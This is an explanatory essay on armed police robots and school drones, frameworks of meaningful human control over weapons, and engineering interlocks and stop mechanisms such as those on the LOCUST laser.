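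### Dallas and San Francisco

In 2016, Dallas police cornered a gunman suspected of killing five officers. After hours of negotiation and an exchange of gunfire, the police chief, David Brown, decided to attach an explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. The blast killed the gunman. *Policing Police Robots*, a law review article, calls this the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force. The robot could not make its own decisions.

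The police kept control of the robot in Dallas. A commander with clear authority chose the target and had hours to think. Brown said that other options would have put officers in grave danger, while critics said that the police had blurred the line between policing and war. The case is a poor guide to faster emergencies, because the gunman was barricaded in a building and the police knew where he was.

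In late 2022, San Francisco approved a policy that would let its police use robots for deadly force (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'*), but it soon reversed course. According to EFF, which had campaigned against the plan, San Francisco became the first city to change its policy to ban police from using deadly force with robots.

A ban on deadly robots does little to control how the police use other machines. *EFF to San Francisco Police* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026) argues that San Francisco's police have since expanded their use of surveillance drones faster than their written policy allows.

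### Axon's Taser drone

In 2021, Axon, which makes the Taser, told its AI ethics board that it planned a version for drones and robots. The board spent more than a year considering the use it found most persuasive, helping police deal with an armed person from a distance. A handheld Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often use guns instead.

*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the safeguards the board wanted. The drone could never be autonomous or carry a lethal weapon. A lock would prevent it from firing until a supervisor had confirmed that the force was lawful and within policy. Officers would have to be at the scene and, unless it was too dangerous, able to see the drone and the suspect. An independent auditor would check any AI that helped with aiming.

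The board still voted 8–4 against a trial. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the meeting, told The Record that some members did not trust the country's 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, to use the weapon well.

Less than three weeks after the vote, and days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and connect them to live cameras. If the Taser failed, the drone could ram the attacker, Fortune (2022) reported. *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone* describes a book by Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, in which the drone takes off automatically when a microphone detects gunfire, and a person decides when to fire. In the company's video, a person also orders the launch.

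Nine of the board's 12 members resigned. *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) said the drone had "no realistic chance of solving the mass shooting problem". Other practical objections were that Tasers cannot penetrate body armour and drones cannot open doors. Friedman said the company's answer was to cut holes in the doors.

MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Axon had paused the project, but the company did not abandon it. By January 2023 Smith was again discussing school drones with teachers and school boards, though the company called them an idea, not a product. Later that year Axon bought a military drone maker, according to The Markup (2023). The ethics board could only advise, and the resignations seem to have influenced Axon more than the board's votes did.

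### Drones against school attackers

A Texas company, Campus Guardian Angel, has brought a similar idea to schools. Its drones weigh about two pounds, carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and can ram an attacker.

A staff member who sees someone with a weapon presses a panic button, which alerts a control room in Austin. Pilots there fly the drones using 3D maps of the school. According to Straight Arrow News' *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, one team member tracks the attacker, while another picks the best camera views and shares them with police. Liaisons talk to teachers and to officers at the scene, and the tactical commander usually has hostage rescue experience. The company aims to respond within five seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate them within 60.

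In Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), a company director says that if a child is walking down a corridor with a gun, operators can use the drone's radio to try to persuade them to put it down. If the attacker is already shooting, the director says, the operators go straight to ramming or pepper gel. The company says that people, not AI, fly the drones.

The drone company asks the police for permission to act but would not wait for it in an emergency, according to *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026). In the most urgent cases, private staff in Texas could therefore decide to use force on someone in Florida. A deputy in the corridor who saw the drone chasing the wrong person would probably have to get a message to Austin before anyone could stop it. Command could be divided in this way even if every pilot followed the company's rules.

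Speed also leaves less time to catch a false alarm. At Kenwood, reviewers took up to two minutes to reject a picture of a bag of crisps. If a teacher had pressed a panic button on seeing that picture, a drone that met the company's target would have reached the student before the reviewers rejected it. Pepper gel is much less dangerous than a bullet, and the pilots might have seen the crisps before firing. But they would have needed a few seconds to look, which would make the company's 60-second goal harder to meet.

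The rollout is small and behind schedule. Florida's legislature provided $557,000 for trials in three districts. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that eight schools in Florida and Georgia planned trials with state grants, and that Deltona High School in Florida, which has 1,700 students, was to get 39 drones. In March the company expected its system to be live in three Florida schools by the end of the month (Hartman, 2026, *Photos*), but by mid-October only Deltona's was, Roebuck reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also counted a school in Colorado. Another school has replaced one of the five first chosen in Georgia, according to WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings*.

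The service costs about $8 per student a month, or roughly $163,000 a year for a school of Deltona's size. Two Texas districts have said they want it but are waiting for money.

The drones have never faced a real attacker, and the trials are unlikely to change that. One database counted 233 incidents involving firearms in US schools in 2025. With roughly 100,000 public schools, one such incident would occur across nine average schools about every 48 years, and the drones could not help in every one. The trials therefore can't show whether the drones save lives, but they could show how often someone raises a false alarm, how quickly pilots notice that it is false, and whether the drones hit bystanders during drills with moving people. EFF points out that the online demonstrations mostly show drones crashing into stationary mannequins.

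### Could remote force save lives?

The best argument for armed machines is that they can arrive before anyone else and that nobody has to risk their life by going in first. At Uvalde, police took 77 minutes to confront and kill the gunman. A drone already in the building might have distracted him while children escaped. Chris Curran, a professor of education policy, told Straight Arrow News that a drone could also enter a room ahead of the officers.

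A remote operator can also wait before using force. An officer who thinks a suspect is about to shoot may fire first in self-defence, but an operator in another building is in no danger and can keep talking. US police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and even the Axon board members who voted against the trial agreed that a remote Taser might prevent some of those deaths. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument in 2024 when he vetoed a ban on armed robots and drones. He said police sometimes use robots to drive armed, barricaded suspects into the open with less-lethal force, according to Putman in *Calif. governor vetoes bill that would prohibit weaponized drones*.

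This benefit depends on the rules changing with the technology. US courts judge police use of force partly from the viewpoint of officers at the scene, who may reasonably fear for their lives. Friedman and colleagues suggest that police agencies may need different rules when no officer is at risk. Without them, an operator who is in no danger might use force as readily as a frightened officer would. If the suspect is threatening a hostage, however, the hostage could still die while the operator waits.

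There is no direct evidence on whether armed drones would reduce police shootings. The nearest evidence comes from handheld Tasers, and it is mixed. Axon paid for a literature review, which found only three studies that tested whether Tasers changed how much force officers used:

- In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, and their use of guns did not fall. Use of force declined after Axon changed its training materials in 2012.
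- In the UK, officers used force 23% more often on shifts that included someone with a Taser. More aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first, which could explain some of the rise.
- In Las Vegas, officers in a training exercise used Tasers in place of more serious force, but they knew they were in no danger.

A drone might do better than a handheld Taser because it can reach armed people whom officers would otherwise shoot, or worse because it can also reach many other people. The Chicago result suggests that training matters, but not that training alone would be enough.

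### Could it make force too easy?

Opponents worry that operators will use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against someone in front of them. Each member of a team may also feel less responsible for a shared decision. The Axon board drew this concern from research on military drones, whose operators follow different rules and target different people than police do. Police trainers could test it by running the same staged emergency with some officers in the room and others watching by video, then comparing how often each group used force on someone harmless.

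Operating a drone from a distance can also hide mistakes from its pilot. EFF raises the possibility that an attacker could shoot at a drone and hit people fleeing behind it, whom the pilot may be unable to see. Hackers could take over an armed machine, as EFF notes they have already done with police surveillance cameras.

Another objection is that police will start to use in ordinary work equipment that was bought for rare emergencies. Supporters of the Taser, for example, present it as an alternative to a gun, but the Policing Project, a research group at New York University that worked with Axon's board, collected cases of officers using Tasers on schoolchildren, elderly people and people in handcuffs.

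Unarmed drones may be following the same path. The sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, wants $9 million in disaster-recovery money for drone docks at schools, fire stations and other sites. In Tampa Bay 28's *Pasco sheriff seeks $9 million for countywide drone program*, a resident says the sheriff's slides list routine uses such as traffic accidents. The drones would be unarmed, but arming an existing fleet is easier than building an armed one from scratch.

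Armed police robots are still rare ten years after Dallas, although US police already had hundreds of bomb-disposal robots in 2016. This is some evidence that armed robots do not spread rapidly, but it only weakly supports leaving the matter to police, because public opposition, local rules and manufacturers' policies may have kept the robots rare.

### Existing and proposed limits

The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants legislation prohibiting armed police drones and robots. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, which the group published on 30 November, Guariglia (2026) warns that no laws protect Americans from police use of these machines. This is true in much of the country, but Illinois has banned police from putting any weapon on a drone, lethal or not, since 2023, according to The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law*.

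In June, EFF had said that an effective policy must cover both drones and robots and forbid them from causing any bodily harm, including with Tasers, pepper spray or rubber bullets, or by ramming. It also said that cities and states should not buy armed machines.

Few existing rules go that far. North Dakota's 2015 law began as a complete ban on armed drones, but a lobbyist had it changed to allow less-lethal weapons, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. In California, a second bill failed in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB93*. New York's police department already bans arming its robots, and a city council member proposed a law in 2026 to make the ban permanent. The bill would also ban using a robot in any way likely to injure someone, but it doesn't cover drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*.

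The Massachusetts House passed a broader bill in 2026 that would make it a crime for anyone to make, sell, own or operate an armed robot or drone. Its definition of a weapon includes chemical irritants (Massachusetts Legislature's *House No. 5444*). But police could use robotic devices in some circumstances, including emergencies with an imminent threat, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*.

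Manufacturers set their own limits on arming their robots and drones, and can change them. Boston Dynamics, which makes a robot dog, forbids customers from arming its robots and says it will revoke the licence of anyone who does, Common Dreams (2022) reported. Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, has become more permissive. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said it had been wrong to suggest that the company would stop the military from arming its drones, according to EFF. Bry was not asked about the police, but his answer suggests that the company is reluctant to restrict its customers.

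Most of these limits deal with weapons and not with who or what chooses the target:

| Limit | What it covers | Would it stop automated targeting? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois law | Any weapon on a police drone | Yes for armed police drones, but not for ground robots |
| North Dakota law | Lethal weapons on police drones | The weapons ban would not stop automated use of Tasers or tear gas |
| San Francisco policy | Deadly force by police robots | Not if the force is less lethal |
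| New York City bill | Weapons on police robots, and uses likely to injure | Yes for robots, but not for drones |
| Massachusetts bill | Weapons on any robot or drone, with exceptions | Yes, except where police may use armed machines |
| Boston Dynamics' policy | Weapons on its own robots | Yes, as long as the company enforces it |
| Axon board's safeguards | Taser drones and robots | Yes, they ban autonomous weapons and require a supervisor's approval |

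A complete ban on arming police robots and drones also rules out weapons fired by software, so it does not need to mention targeting. But it does not stop an unarmed drone from automatically tracking the wrong person and leading armed officers to that person. A ban that lists specific weapons may also miss a drone that rams people, since the drone itself causes the harm.

Illinois's ban applies to law enforcement agencies, so it might not cover a private company that flies drones with pepper gel inside a school. The Massachusetts bill would cover that company because it applies to anyone.

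A law that allows armed machines in emergencies needs a separate rule about who controls them. The Axon board's safeguards are a useful model because they restrict both the weapon and the decision to fire. But a supervisor who sees only the operator's video could approve the operator's mistake, so they need another source of information, such as an officer who can see the suspect directly.

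## What meaningful human control requires

A supervisor who sees only what the operator or the machine sees may repeat their mistakes. The higher standard usually called "meaningful human control" requires people to understand, direct and answer for a system's use of force, not merely be present. Campaigners, lawyers and philosophers have proposed several tests for it, which sometimes lead to different conclusions about the same case.

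### Where the idea came from

In 2011 Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be legal. In 2013 a minister promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. The British campaign group Article 36 pointed out the conflict in *Killer Robots* (2013) and argued that the promise needed a definition of human control, because even a fully autonomous weapon has a human who sets the limits of its mission.

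The group proposed that people should have meaningful control over each individual attack. Operators and planners would need information about the target area, why the system had picked out an object, the mission's aim and the weapon's likely effects. An operator would have to take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the result. Article 36 (2015) later added that control must involve more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

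Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, drew their account from weapons already in use. They also want operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to have enough information to know that an attack is lawful. Their new third component requires designers to build and test the weapon so that people can control it, and armed forces to train operators properly. These steps matter because an operator can't make up for an untested weapon in the middle of an attack. Their think tank, CNAS (2015), took no position on whether governments should adopt the concept.

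Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by a Stockholm peace research institute and the Red Cross, divided control into three kinds of measure:

- Limits on the weapon, such as which targets it may attack, where, and for how long, and a way to switch it off.
- Limits on its surroundings, such as using it only where there are no civilians.
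- Human supervision, with the ability to step in.

Limits built into a weapon, control of the area where it is used, and human supervision should together make the user reasonably certain of the weapon's effects. In a civilian emergency, police mostly can't control the area, since they can't empty a school before looking for a gunman. They would have to rely on supervision, which often fails, and on the weapon's built-in limits.

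### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) presents the most developed theory of the concept. It argues that having a person present is not enough, because that person may be able to influence only the less important parts of a process or may not understand what the system can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. It holds that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is truly their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt both conditions to people who act through machines.

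The first adapted condition is tracking. The system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the relevant facts had been different. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies, but it had learned to detect snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference between the animals.

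The second requirement is tracing. It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one designer or user who properly understood the system and their own responsibility for it. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when they crash, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check in advance that the cockpit automation will allow a safe response in an emergency. If the pilot did so but the designers had misunderstood their own system, the designers may be responsible.

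A system can meet both conditions and still do evil, because the reasons it tracks may be bad. The theory also leaves open whose reasons count.

### The tests applied to Kenwood

A simple check for human presence would pass Kenwood easily, since people handled every step after the software's first detection. Tracking gives a more mixed result:

| Step | Was a person involved? | Did the step respond to whether there was a gun? |
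| --- | --- | --- |
| Software flags the student's hand | No | Poorly, since it reacted to the hand's position and angle |
| Company staff forward the image | Yes | Partly, since they looked but judged it wrongly |
| Safety staff cancel the alert | Yes | Yes |
| Principal reports the alert | Yes | No, since the principal had missed the cancellation |
| Police arrive and draw their guns | Yes | No, since they were acting on the principal's report |
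| Police search the students | Yes | Yes, since they found no gun and left |

The police came even though the safety staff had cancelled the alert, just as they would have if the staff had confirmed the gun. The armed response therefore did not depend on the judgement of the people whose job was to decide whether it was needed. Reviewers were there to correct the software's mistake and did, so tracking failed only when their correction did not reach the police.

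*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree. That fits this case because the response adjusted to the facts, but only after officers had pointed guns at four students.

Tracing is harder to judge. The safety staff understood that the software made mistakes, but not that an alert they had cancelled was still spreading. The principal did not know about the cancellation. The people most likely to have foreseen the danger are those at the district and at Omnilert who decided that fifteen people would receive each alert and how those recipients would learn of a cancellation. Nobody has published evidence that any of them did. If none did, the arrangement failed this test too, although they may still be at fault for not considering the danger.

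### The tests applied to Patriot

The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 were at their station and launched the missile themselves. This meets a requirement that operators be present, and even Article 36's requirement that they take a positive action. But the crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry quoted in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021).

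Tracking asks whether anything would have gone differently had the object been an enemy missile:

1. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, which made a false match more likely.
2. The battery sent an identification query and got no reply. An enemy missile would not have replied either, so the silence did not distinguish between them.
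3. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had no other information that pointed to a friendly jet.

At every step, the friendly jet produced the same result as a missile would have, so tracking failed completely.

Tracing leads to a different conclusion. The person who made the call was a 22-year-old lieutenant, fresh out of training, who did not know the software's weaknesses. But tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, so some people in the programme understood the danger. Tracing therefore places responsibility on those who knew and let crews go to war without a warning.

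This is also a weakness of the tracing test. If one well-informed official is enough to pass it, an army could do so while keeping its crews ignorant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven might reply that an official who understood the flaw but stayed silent did not fully understand their own responsibility. Even so, the test is better for identifying who should be held responsible for a shootdown than for preventing one.

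The second Patriot shootdown involved an officer, an order and a missile launch, so it would pass a test for human presence. But the order was not an order to fire, and the software skipped the extra check that commanders had wanted, so the attack did not track the commanders' reasons.

The tests can also disagree in the other direction, because a system could pass the tracking test with nobody present. Nobody ordered the five-second trading pause that helped end the 2010 flash crash, but it responded to exactly the danger its designers had in mind. An unstoppable gun that shot only real attackers could also pass. Where force is involved, tracking should therefore be required in addition to somebody's power to stop the system.

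### Who answers for a mistake

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a highly autonomous weapon. Its programmers could not predict its choices and might have warned that it could go wrong. The commander's order would not have determined the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

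Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that convicting someone of an international crime requires proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Everyone involved could deny having any of these by pointing to their own small part in the decision and to the machine's complexity.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) replies that there is no responsibility gap, because people always decide to build and deploy a weapon, and those decisions form a chain of responsibility. But knowing who made the decisions is not enough to establish who is to blame.

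Tracing is a better reply. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that nobody can predict what it will attack is responsible for taking that risk, much like the drunk driver. Tracing does not cover cases in which everyone took reasonable care. In some of these, perhaps nobody deserves blame, as with many accidents involving ordinary machines, though a government can still compensate the victims. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than Sparrow suggests. It is most troubling where many people each made only a small mistake.

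The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described another danger, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and its makers. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Bode and Watts make a similar point about Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian air-defence crew shot down in January 2020. Iranian commanders had warned crews of incoming cruise missiles. The operator could not reach superiors and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Iranian leaders attributed the shootdown to human error. At Kenwood, the principal could become a moral crumple zone for missing a cancellation that was easy to miss. So far, though, the students are suing the company, the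 county and the school board as well as individual officials.

There are also good objections to Elish's idea. The nearest operator is sometimes at fault, as investigators found the captain of the Gettysburg to be. Excusing operators could also make them less careful. In Skitka's flight simulator, students who felt the automated aid had taken over responsibility made more errors. And blame does not always fall on the operator. The US inquiry into the Vincennes blamed nobody on the American side, so Elish's idea describes one way blame can be misplaced but doesn't predict where it will fall.

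The easiest way to close a responsibility gap is to name an operator who must always answer for the system, but this can create a moral crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible without giving them real control is unfair and may not stand up in court. A fairer rule would hold each person responsible for what they could have known and changed, which was very little in the Patriot lieutenant's case.

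### Whether the term is too vague

The phrase "meaningful human control" is now widely used, but Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that it still has no universally accepted definition. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, points out in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the phrase could refer to control over a weapon, over its selection and attack of targets, or over each individual attack.

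Amoroso and Tamburrini think this "constructive ambiguity" has been useful because it lets governments with different views negotiate. But a rule this ambiguous would be useless to a court, because it could give opposite answers about the same attack. Under one approach, which Amoroso and Tamburrini associate with the Netherlands, commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. By that standard, people arguably controlled the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, since they had chosen the petrol station in advance. Others want a person to decide shortly before each attack, and by that standard nobody controlled the drone.

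Their solution is to stop looking for one formula and to require different levels of control for different uses. They adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who chooses the target? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person chooses it and starts the attack | The Dallas police robot |
| 2 | Software suggests several and a person chooses | A screen listing suspected drones for an operator to pick from |
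| 3 | Software chooses and a person must approve | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| 4 | Software chooses and attacks unless a person stops it | Patriot in automatic mode |
| 5 | Software chooses and attacks with nobody involved after launch | The Zaporizhzhia drone, if its software worked as investigators believe |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default. Level 3 might be acceptable for targets that planners had identified in advance, or where a person had confirmed that no civilians were present. Level 4 might be acceptable for defending occupied sites and vehicles, for instance against incoming rockets. Level 5 would never count as meaningful control.

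Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme clearly requires a person to choose every target in policing and schools, because civilians are everywhere. The scheme is less satisfactory for air defence, because its exception for defending occupied sites could have covered Patriot in 2003, when thousands of friendly flights were in range. It also allows rules to depend on where a weapon operates, and an exception for defensive weapons should depend on how many harmless aircraft are nearby.

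### Whether practice has already lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue that armed forces have been settling how much control humans should have over weapons without debating it. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied five shootdowns in detail. Software took over the operators' tasks one update at a time, until people who had once controlled the weapon mostly watched it and had only seconds to object. The armed forces of at least 89 countries operate air-defence systems. Bode and Watts fear that this "meaningless" control has become the accepted norm and will undercut any stricter standard that diplomats agree on.

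In their view, operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it goes wrong, understand the situation around them, be able to question the system's choice, and be able to call off the attack. The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of the first three requirements.

Patriot's history supports the claim that standards can slip, since the US Army came to accept an automatic mode it had first told units not to use. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defensive systems may be another example, because they partly justify it as a way to win over governments worried about weapons already in service. But nobody can tell from five shootdowns how well crews control these systems on ordinary days. Standards can also rise, as when the US Navy judged the captain of the Gettysburg more strictly than it had judged the captain of the Vincennes.

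Bode and Watts also consider the interaction between operator and machine more important than limits set in advance, because the interaction is what matters at the moment of attack. The industrial accidents suggest otherwise, since no supervisor could have reacted in time to stop a Therac-25 overdose, but an independent circuit could have. A system should rely on its operator as little as possible, but where it does, Bode and Watts's three conditions are a good minimum.

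### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think armed forces should aim for "meaningful human command" rather than control, which they take to mean that a person directly oversees a machine and can intervene. Direct oversight requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it gives up the speed that made the machine worth having. Their proposal is modelled on mission command, an approach with roots in the Prussian army. A commander sets out the purpose of a mission, the result wanted and the limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Accountability would rest on the rules and norms of the whole unit, not on one person's ability to override a machine.

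This objection applies to a narrow idea of control. Tracking does not require anyone to steer or watch a machine continuously, and a machine that carried out its commander's intent would be tracking the commander's reasons. The disagreement is over whether a person must be able to intervene.

The paper illustrates its proposal with a fictional story in which an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this but has no signal, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the message arrives, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

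The vehicle probably made the right choice, but it was unarmed, and a mistake would mostly have caused delay. If an armed drone had orders to check with its commander before attacking anything outside a certain area, the same freedom could let it attack without checking whenever it lost contact. The commander could not undo that attack by disapproving of it afterwards. Mission command also relies on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that this does not apply to machines. Their idea may suit vehicles that carry supplies or casualties, but any limit on a weapon's use of force needs to hold even when the link fails, especially near civilians.

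### Scoring control with numbers

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, tried to turn meaningful human control into a number. They studied software that states use to attack computer systems, and gave each operation a mark from 0 to 1 on five questions. How well did the state understand the software (*U*)? Could it predict the targets (*P*)? Could it override the software (*O*)? Did it have time to intervene (*T*)? Could anyone audit the software's actions afterwards (*A*)? The total is a weighted average:

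Score = 0.25*U* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*

The pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian. It is 0.875 when that chance is 85% and 0.98 when it is 100%. Eleven real operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66, so all failed. A hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91, enough to pass at 85% but not at 100%.

Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that their weights have no empirical basis. They gave the most weight, 0.30, to the ability to override because European law and Red Cross guidance emphasise it, but no study shows that 0.30 is more accurate than 0.20 or 0.50. To estimate the weights from evidence, they would need a large set of operations in which the degree of human control was known, and no such dataset exists. They designed an expert panel to set the weights but did not run it.

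The pass mark for understanding the software is just as arbitrary. An 85% chance that a target is civilian leads to a pass mark of 0.85, although the two numbers measure different things.

Adding up the marks can also hide a dangerous weakness. A system with full marks on everything else and 0.60 for override would score 0.88 and pass. Yet on this scale, 0.50 means that the command to stop depends on a link that may not be available. Nayak and colleagues recognise this problem and also require each mark to meet its own minimum. But any system that meets every minimum automatically reaches the pass mark, so the weights no longer affect which systems pass.

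Their finding that the eleven operations lacked meaningful control does not depend on the weights, because each operation fell short on all five questions, but it does depend on the marks. They gave the lowest mark wherever public records lacked the information, which made failure more likely, although they suggest it made failure less likely. As a check, they had three copies of a language model mark the same cases. The copies gave the real operations even lower scores, but they also gave the imaginary system only 0.80 to 0.82, below the pass mark. The method may therefore be able to identify very poor control, but it has not reliably identified good control.

 

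Experiments could test Nayak and colleagues' weights directly, whereas an expert panel would only replace their judgement with a wider range of opinion. An army or police force could plant errors in realistic exercises, vary how much operators know, how long they have and how easily they can stop the system, and count how many errors the operators stop in time. The results would show how much each factor matters, at least for that system and those operators.

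## Technical limits, interlocks and stop mechanisms

Supervisors are often too slow or too poorly informed to stop a machine's mistake, so engineers also build in limits that work without human intervention. These range from a metal stop that keeps a gun from swinging too far to software that prevents firing when an aircraft is behind the target. Some of these limits create a new danger because they can also block force when people need it.

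### How each measure works and fails

| Measure | What triggers it | What it does | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area limit | The weapon or target crosses a boundary | Blocks or ends the attack | The weapon has its own position wrong, or bystanders are inside the area |
| Time limit | A clock runs out | Ends the search for targets | Bystanders arrive before then |
| Target-type limit | The object is not on the permitted list | Blocks the attack | A harmless object resembles a permitted one |
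| Interlock | A sensor or switch detects an unsafe condition | Prevents firing | The sensor misses the danger, or the interlock blocks a necessary shot |
| Two-person approval | Someone asks to fire or send an alert | Waits for another person to agree | Both people rely on the same wrong information |
| Automatic pause | The system acts unusually fast or often | Halts it for a set time | The pause covers only one of several systems |
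| Stop command | A person presses a button | Ends the action | The command arrives late or not at all |
| Default on lost contact | The operator's signal disappears | Lands, holds fire or carries on | The default is dangerous in that setting |

Limits on a weapon's operating time and area reduce how much harm it can do, but do not make it any better at choosing targets. A drone flying at 20 metres per second can get 12 km from its launch point in ten minutes, but only 2.4 km in two. Cutting its flight time to a fifth therefore cuts the area it could reach to a twenty-fifth.

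The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons with autonomous functions to complete an attack within the time and area their commander intended, or else break it off or request input from an operator. Scharre (2023) pointed out that the limit on area was new, but that the directive now requires only "sufficient confidence" in the weapon's behaviour, where the earlier version used the word "ensure". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, so these requirements may change.

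Governments can also limit who else uses an area. In October 2026 the US banned unauthorised drones within one nautical mile of the Mexican border (Ryan, 2026, *New Drone Restrictions In Place Along Southern Border*). If most people obey, a larger share of the drones in that strip will be hostile, so a shot at one is less likely to be a mistake. But government drones can still fly there with permission, and soldiers need to be able to identify them.

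Two-person approval works best when each person checks something different. In a counter-drone crew, one person could assess the target on camera while another checks it against a list of friendly flights.

An automatic pause can keep a weapon from repeating an error. For example, it could block a second shot until someone reports what the first one hit, which might have prevented the near miss with the second Gettysburg jet. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second trading pause was enough to bring back buyers, but people under attack may not have five seconds. An attacker who knew about the pause could also trigger it with a cheap decoy.

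A stop command needs a route that does not depend on the faulty part. If a stop button sends its signal through software that has frozen, pressing it may do nothing. The repaired Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had a separate cut-off circuit for this purpose.

### Choosing a safe default

A small drone that loses contact with its operator can usually land, but a defence system has no equally safe option because switching it off may leave people exposed to attack. The US Air Force's 2003 ban on Patriot units firing without permission carried the same risk.

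Whether a weapon should hold fire or shoot by default depends on how likely an unidentified object is to be an attacker. Suppose that letting an attacking drone through would kill ten people on average, and that shooting down a harmless aircraft would kill one. Holding fire would then kill fewer people on average if fewer than one in 11 unidentified objects were hostile. That is nearly always true around a civilian airport, but may not be at a military base under bombardment. The Department of Defense directive makes some allowance for such bases. It does not require its special senior review for supervised weapons that defend occupied sites against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people.

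A system can also have modes between firing freely and switching off. It could keep tracking objects and warn people to take shelter, hand control to another crew, or complete only the attacks a person has already approved.

Attackers can jam a laser weapon's radio link to exploit how it responds to losing contact. If it is set to hold fire, jamming disables it. If it is set to keep firing, it does so without human supervision.

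### LOCUST's checks before firing

LOCUST, the laser used in both Texas incidents of February 2026, combines several of these measures. AeroVironment makes it, and the Army's vehicle-mounted version has a power of 20 kilowatts, according to C4ISRNET's *US military eyes high energy laser dome for domestic air defense* (2026). A senior director at the company, Westman (2026), in *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?*, gives examples of what the system checks when an operator presses the fire button:

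- The laser is pointing away from protected "keep-out" zones.
- Its internal parts are working within safe limits.
- It has locked on to a target.
- The safety interlock switches are in the right position.
- The software has passed its own safety checks.

Westman compares each check to a vote, and a single "no" prevents firing. A command system that combines data from radar, aircraft transponders and other sensors can also block firing if a protected aircraft is nearby. Monitoring continues during the shot, and the laser can switch off within a fraction of a second.

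Westman says the company's team has engaged more than 1,000 drone targets in tests over four years without incident. But 1,000 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 330, at the 95% confidence level. The real rate could be higher if the tests were easier than actual use.

None of the checks Westman lists establishes whether the target is a threat. Locking on means only that the laser is following an object. Every check could have been passed in both Texas incidents, when the targets were an apparent party balloon and a border agency's drone. AeroVironment claims in a May press release, *AV’s LOCUST Demonstrates Landmark Capability at White Sands with JIATF-401 and FAA* (2026), that the automatic shut-off ensures the laser "only engages validated targets", but does not explain who or what validates them.

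### The White Sands tests

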